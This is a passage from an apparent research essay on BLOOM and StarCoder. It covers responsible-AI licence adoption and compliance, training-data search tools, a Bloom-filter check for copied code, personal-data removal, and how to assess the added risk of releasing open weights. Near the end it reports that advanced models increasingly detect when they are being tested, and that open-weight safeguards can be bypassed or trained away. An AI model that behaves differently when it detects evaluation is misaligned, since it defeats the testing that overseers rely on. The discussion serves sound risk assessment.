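For the 2024 paper, the researchers examined 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face that stated a licence. RAILs covered 24.0% of them, behind Apache at 38.1%. In September 2022, the RAIL share had been 1%, or 209 repositories. Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator released under a RAIL. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions, so not all of the 41,700 RAIL repositories reflect a separate decision to choose such a licence. By downloads, RAILs came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

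The researchers also interviewed four developers who had chosen a RAIL. The developers said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it might be used, and that ordinary software licences were a poor fit for models. One said that writing a licence was "not our expertise". The interviews can show why these four chose a RAIL, but not why most developers chose something else.

In a third part of the study, the team compared 77 clauses from seven licences and grouped them into 22 kinds of restriction. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal uses. Fewer dealt with medicine or the military.

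By the time of the 2025 paper, RAILs covered 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face that stated a licence, or roughly 79,000 of about 650,000. That was half the earlier share, but the number of models with RAILs still rose because the site had grown so much. McDuff and colleagues describe this as increasing adoption, which is true of the number but not of the share.

The 2025 paper also reports on an online tool the team built for writing custom RAILs. People used it to create 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests. More than half covered a model, and nearly half covered source code. The most common type allowed only research use. Clauses against deception, illegal uses and malware were the most popular, and clauses about death or injury were the least. These rankings are a rough guide at best, because the tool selected ten of its 25 clauses by default. About half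 the users kept the default selection, and they may have had no strong views about particular clauses.

### Whether users keep to the terms

No study has measured how often people use BLOOM or StarCoder for forbidden purposes, and McDuff and colleagues explain why this would be hard. Scanning public code can show which programs contain a model, but not what people do with those programs. Watermarks in a model's output, or hidden "fingerprints" in the model itself, might one day help trace misuse, but somebody would still have to collect reports and act on them. The researchers suggest a public forum for complaints, modelled on those for open source software.

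It is easier to check whether developers pass the restrictions on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into 136,375 software projects on GitHub and compared the stated licences. Where a model had a licence written for machine learning, a category that includes RAILs, only 0.4% of the linked projects also had one. Across all types of licence, the researchers classed 35.5% of the links between models and projects as violations. Most involved a project with a permissive licence, such as MIT, built on a model with a machine-learning licence.

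These figures probably overstate the number of real breaches. StarCoder's licence does not cover source code, so a programmer can put an MIT licence on a program that uses StarCoder and still respect the restrictions on the model. Many programs also download a model from Hugging Face when they run, so their developers may never share the model themselves and would then have no duty to pass on its terms. The result also depends heavily on the rules the researchers applied. When they used the European Union's table of compatible licences, which was not designed for AI models, the share of violations fell from 35.5% to 3.2%.

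Relicensing a fine-tuned model is a clearer problem, because it is plainly a modification of the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they were built from. When the licence changed, it was usually from a restrictive one, such as an OpenRAIL or the licences of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, to a more permissive one. Some developers may not have known that they had to keep the original restrictions, and people who download the relicensed versions may never learn about those restrictions.

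### Objections to the licences

Supporters of open source object that a model with use restrictions is not open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition, does not allow a licence to discriminate against any "field of endeavor". In its later definition of open source AI, the OSI includes the freedom to run a system for any purpose and asks developers to release their code and parameters, and their training data where possible. BigCode accepts that StarCoder's licence does not meet the OSI's definition of open source. Still, BLOOM and StarCoder came with far more information about their training data than many models without use restrictions. Many of those models also fall short of the OSI's definition of open source AI because their developers published only the parameters.

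Defenders of RAILs reply that the realistic alternative was less access. According to another article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers worried about misuse had almost no option before BLOOM except to close access. This is a fair description of developers who would otherwise have kept their models private, but it is less convincing as a general defence because others were willing to publish without such restrictions. Li and colleagues themselves cite earlier models whose developers had released both the parameters and the training data under permissive terms.

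RAILs also conflict in practice with some open source licences. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License does not let anyone add restrictions when passing on code, so a developer can't put a RAIL on work that includes code under that licence. The Apache licence does allow new terms.

A second complaint is that the restrictions are vague. Contractor and colleagues cite an older licence, for the data format JSON, which requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", a condition almost anyone can believe they meet. The BLOOM and StarCoder licences are much more specific, but some of their clauses reach further than their drafters probably intended. StarCoder's licence forbids placing generated code in a public context without stating that a machine wrote it. Read literally, this covers a programmer who accepts one suggestion from StarCoder and publishes the program without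 a note. BigCode's own example, an app that fails to tell its users that a model writes the code, is a more sensible target, but BigCode's explanations are not part of the licence.

A researcher objected to BLOOM's version of this clause in yjernite's discussion thread, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. The researcher works on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship, but the method fails if the text is labeled as machine-written. A BigScience member promised to discuss the point. The StarCoder clause covers only public contexts, so it would allow hidden messages in private emails but not in public posts.

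Critics can also point out that neither licence stops criminals from ignoring it, and Li and colleagues accept that published parameters are nearly impossible to retract. Contractor and colleagues' point about corporate lawyers is the best reply, because a licence can influence companies that have a reputation and money to lose. It also gives them a reason to put restrictions in their own terms of service. A licence is therefore likely to do more about careless medical or legal products than about malware, whose creators already risk prosecution.

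Finally, as licences multiply, it can become hard to know what they require. A developer who combines models under different RAILs will probably have to follow the stricter set of restrictions. Even specialists can mix up the names. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues called StarCoder's licence "CodeML OpenRAIL", the name of the earlier version. They recommend "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a common list of clauses. This would make licences easier to compare, but their tool still produced hundreds of separate licences in just over a year.

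### Licences of recent open-weight models

Many developers still restrict how their models are used, but write their own terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the terms for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Stable Diffusion and Alibaba's Qwen. All five prohibit harmful, illegal and deceptive uses, much as BLOOM's licence did, but the consequences of a breach differ. Llama 4 users can lose their licence, while the developers of Gemma, DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion can restrict a person's use. Qwen combines an ordinary Apache 2.0 licence with a separate usage policy that its model cards don't mention, so people who download the model could easily miss it.

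Other developers have dropped use restrictions, sometimes only temporarily. The Chinese company DeepSeek included restrictions in the licence for its V3 model but released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open source licence and then back to a RAIL. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about clauses that no court has interpreted. Mistral and IBM have also released major models under open source licences. Microsoft did the same with its Phi models, but added guidance that users should obey the law and take care in high-risk settings. Anyone who objects to the terms of a RAIL can now choose a capable model without them, which limits how much misuse any one licence can prevent.

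## Open release as a check on developers and as a source of risk

The BLOOM and StarCoder papers make two arguments that open release keeps developers accountable. One is that it lets outsiders inspect the model. Li and colleagues point out that access only through a company's online service limits research on safety and on how a model works inside. With the parameters and the training data, outsiders can look for faults that the developers missed or had no reason to publish.

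Le Scao and colleagues write that most researchers could not afford to develop large models, and that most models were therefore trained mainly on English. They compare design choices in a widely used technology to regulations, because both shape people's lives, but add that technology companies don't have to consult the people affected.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept both arguments with conditions. At least five of the paper's 25 authors also worked on BLOOM, so its view is not wholly independent. They note that parameters are enough for some research, but that tracing a bias to its origin, or checking whether test questions leaked into training, requires the data too. Publishing parameters also lets many more people adapt a model, but does little to increase the number who can build one. Kapoor and colleagues put the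 computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million. At the same hourly price, the first stage of StarCoder's training would have cost about $580,000, still far more than most volunteers could afford.

The inspection argument is easier to test, because both projects built tools for it and Akiki worked on some of them.

### Searching BLOOM's training data

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023), the paper on BLOOM's training data, lists Akiki as one of five equal lead contributors. BigScience could redistribute only 223 of the corpus's 498 datasets. Researchers can apply for access to the whole corpus, but at 1.6 terabytes it is too large for anyone to read in full.

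The ROOTS Search Tool (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) lets anyone search the whole ROOTS corpus from a web page. It offers two kinds of search. Exact search uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the section it has to search. With 1.6 trillion positions, this takes about 41 halvings. The text must match exactly, including capital letters and punctuation.

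Fuzzy search finds passages that share words with the query. The team cut the documents into snippets of at most 128 words and built 13 indexes, most of them for a single language. A standard formula called BM25 then ranks each snippet $s$ against a query $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,s)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,s)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,s)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|s|/L\right)}$$

Here $f(w,s)$ counts how often the word $w$ appears in the snippet, $|s|$ is the snippet's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The weight $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. A snippet therefore ranks high if it contains the query's unusual words, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before.

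Piktus and colleagues used the tool to look for several kinds of problem:

- **False claims.** They found at least five snippets, all from the web-crawl collection OSCAR, arguing that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.
- **Unlisted languages.** The corpus contains some Danish and Ukrainian, although neither is among its 46 languages.
- **Memorised text.** BLOOM correctly continued Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appears in at least 47 places, but not a line from *Macbeth* that appears in at least seven.
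- **Processing errors.** One news article had lost its opening paragraphs.

They also asked BLOOM to continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into", and four of ten continuations mentioned guns or death. Earlier researchers had reported violent continuations from GPT-3 66% of the time. Ten samples are too few to compare the two models, since BLOOM's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Searching the training data was more informative. Many OSCAR passages containing "Two Muslims" mentioned violence or terrorism, while passages from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied. This suggests where the association came from but doesn't prove it, because finding a text in the training data doesn't show that it caused a particular output.

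The clearest audit by an outsider concerns XNLI, a test of models' reasoning in many languages. William Held, who is not among BLOOM's authors, used the tool to show that XNLI is unsuitable for testing BLOOM because the training data is contaminated. If a company keeps its data private, its own staff can still run this kind of check, but everyone else has to take its scores on trust.

The tool is less useful for getting anything changed. Users can flag a result that violates their privacy or copyright, but the team collected these flags mainly for future research. BigScience's data governance ended with the project, so the flags would lead to removals only if a later project acted on them. The team chose to show users short snippets instead of whole documents to protect the data. Links to the original pages exist for only part of the corpus.

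### Checking StarCoder's output for copying

StarCoder's attribution tools address the narrower risk that a programmer who accepts a suggestion from the model will unknowingly copy someone's code and break its licence. With the project's add-on for the code editor VS Code, the user can run a quick check for copied text and then search for its source.

The quick check uses a Bloom filter that Marone and Van Durme (2023) built from StarCoder's training data for *Data Portraits*. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To record a string, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new string, the program computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the string was never recorded. If all of them are 1, it probably was, although other strings may have set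 the same bits.

A well-designed filter with a false-match rate of $p$ needs this many bits per string:

$$-\frac{\ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

For a rate of one in 1,000, this comes to about 14 bits, whereas a 50-character string takes at least 400. The StarCoder filter therefore fits into 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data.

To save space, Marone and Van Durme divided each training file into consecutive blocks of 50 characters and recorded only those blocks. The program then checks every 50-character stretch of the model's output. A copied passage of 99 characters or more must contain at least one complete block, but a shorter one may straddle two blocks and go undetected.

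Suppose the first function below is in the training data and the model writes the second:

```python
# In the training data
def remove_outliers(values, limit):
    centre = sum(values) / len(values)
    return [v for v in values if abs(v - centre) <= limit]

# Written by the model
def remove_outliers(data, cutoff):
    mean = sum(data) / len(data)
    return [x for x in data if abs(x - mean) <= cutoff]
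```

If the model had copied the whole first function, the filter would have caught it, even with different indentation. The filter misses the second version, the same function with new variable names, because the two never share 50 characters in a row. If the model had copied only the original's 54-character last line, the filter would have caught it at best one time in ten.

The search index can help with the renamed version. It cuts code into overlapping three-character pieces and ranks files with BM25, so a file with the same function name and similar expressions could appear near the top. The result includes the file's repository, which the filter can't provide. But a high rank shows only similarity, and users have to decide whether the model copied anything. They also have little reason to run the search if the filter found no match, so a renamed copy could easily go unnoticed.

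False matches are a smaller problem. A 500-character suggestion contains 451 overlapping strings. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false match, the suggestion has about a one-in-three chance of at least one. Several matches in a row are much stronger evidence of copying. Marone and Van Durme built a similar filter from a general text collection called the Pile and tested it on newspaper articles written after the Pile was made. They found isolated matches but no runs. The filter also separated these articles perfectly from passages of the Pile, about 700 times faster than a full search. This was an easy test because every passage was either new or copied word for word, and edited copies are harder to detect.

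Neither tool can tell distinctive code from standard phrases that thousands of programmers use. Marone and Van Durme also warn that people could use such a checker to disguise plagiarism, by changing a passage until it no longer matches.

Akiki's link to the search index is Spacerini, a program for building search engines over text collections. Akiki, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) report in *Spacerini* that BigCode used the program to test different ways of splitting up code for search. The final index runs on Elasticsearch instead. Li and colleagues don't name the people who built it, and there is no evidence that Akiki was one of them.

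### Consent and personal data

Programmers whose code is in The Stack chose licences that allow reuse, but many did so before anyone trained language models on code. BigCode therefore built "Am I in The Stack", a web page that shows programmers which of their repositories are in the dataset and lets them request removal in two clicks.

By the time the team processed StarCoder's training data, 44 people had opted out. Most programmers had probably never heard of The Stack, so this low number doesn't show that everyone else agreed. Some of those who opted out said BigCode should have asked permission first. Others thought it unfair to use their work without payment, or worried about legal liability if a model reproduced their code.

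BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. The participants came mainly from North America and Europe, and BigCode found some of them through the Alan Turing Institute and The Turing Way, where people already tend to favour open research. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what programmers in general think.

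An opt-out also has limited effect because permissive licences let others copy the code into their own repositories, and those copies stay in the dataset when the original repository is removed. Hughes and colleagues report that people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. The terms of use require users to switch to the latest version, but BigCode can't delete their copies of older versions. Removing particular information from a trained model remains an unsolved technical problem.

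BigCode put more work into removing personal data before training. It paid 1,399 workers in 35 countries to mark names, passwords and other private details in 12,000 short files. The team used the results to train a detector, then ran it over the training data and replaced what it found. On a test set of 4,000 files, the detector performed as follows:

| Type of data | Share found | Share of detections that were correct |
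|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| Names | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| Passwords | 96.0% | 70.9% |
| Internet addresses | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| Secret keys | 80.8% | 62.4% |

This was a large improvement for keys. On the same test, SantaCoder's filters found only 49% of them, and fewer than 4% of the strings the filters flagged were real keys. Even so, the new detector missed about one key in five, and a single working key can give a stranger access to someone's account. Hughes and colleagues' summary score of 90% does not show this weakness. The team also left usernames in code files because the detector could not find them reliably.

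BLOOM's team similarly found a large amount of personal information in OSCAR, and ran a simpler filter over the dataset before training. The stored copy of OSCAR remained unfiltered, so the ROOTS Search Tool hides personal details each time it displays a result. Both projects had to protect the people described in the data more carefully as they gave outsiders more access to it.

### What developers can't take back

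BigCode kept some material private. Only approved researchers can access the annotated personal data, and BigCode chose not to release a dataset of malicious code it had identified, although security researchers might have found it useful. But once it published StarCoder, it could not withdraw the model or control who used it. Li and colleagues accept that wider access makes harm more likely.

Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer normally can't see what people do with their copies of a model, although companies that host it may be able to help monitor use. Users can also ignore the licence or remove safeguards through further training.

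In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023), who worked at Hugging Face and is also among BLOOM's authors, describes six levels of access:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | only what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | access that widens over time | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted access | a website or app for entering prompts | Midjourney |
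| Cloud or API access | a connection for their own programs, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | the parameters | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | the parameters, training data and code | BLOOM |

Releases lower in the table are easier to audit, but their misuse is harder to control. The upper levels also carry risks, because a few companies make the decisions and the public may learn little about a system's faults. Leaks can also defeat these restrictions. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion online before publishing the parameters, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

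BLOOM doesn't quite fit Solaiman's fully open level, which requires a system to be completely public, because BigScience could freely share fewer than half of ROOTS's datasets. As Solaiman acknowledges, developers can open different parts of a system to different degrees.

The search tools described above rely on training data, while much of the danger comes from the parameters. A company could let outsiders check its training data without releasing its model. Marone and Van Durme suggest that even the developer of a private model could publish a Bloom filter, which would reveal little of the underlying text. The value of the ROOTS Search Tool is therefore not in itself a reason to publish BLOOM's parameters, although outsiders would still need a model's parameters to study how it works inside.

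### Measuring the added risk

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, consider both the risks of open release and other ways to achieve its aims. They warn about disinformation, email scams and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues respond that all of these existed before open-weight models, so what matters is the additional risk from releasing one. They propose six steps for assessing it:

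1. Identify who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Establish how serious the problem already is without open-weight models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models make the problem worse.
5. Consider how easily new defences could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But it can't show by itself that open release adds risk or that it is safe.

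Kapoor and colleagues judged that the added risk of open release depends on the type of misuse. They considered it low in early 2024 for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the models too, and a company monitoring its own service would struggle to distinguish an attacker from a legitimate tester. They considered the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image generators had made it much easier for non-experts to create images of a specific person, and there had been real victims.

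They say malware needs a separate analysis, which they don't provide. For StarCoder in 2023, the added risk was probably small, because OpenAI already offered one model that was about as good at general programming and another that was clearly better. However, a criminal running StarCoder on their own computer could not lose access to it, and general programming tests only roughly measure skill at writing malware.

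A low risk estimate for one model doesn't show that the next will also be low-risk. In their finding on security flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and open-weight models have become far more capable since then. They also acknowledge that their method can't anticipate unknown kinds of harm or weigh risks against benefits. If developers compare each release only with the models already available, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

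The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing a new model with existing tools and private models, but reports that most evaluations fail to do this systematically. It also argues that one comparison at release is not enough, citing DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. If people can bypass such a model's safeguards, its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further training by others can weaken the safeguards again. Testing before release has also become less reliable because advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The framework therefore proposes deciding in advance what would trigger a new evaluation. It reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open-weight models that surpass the best private ones.
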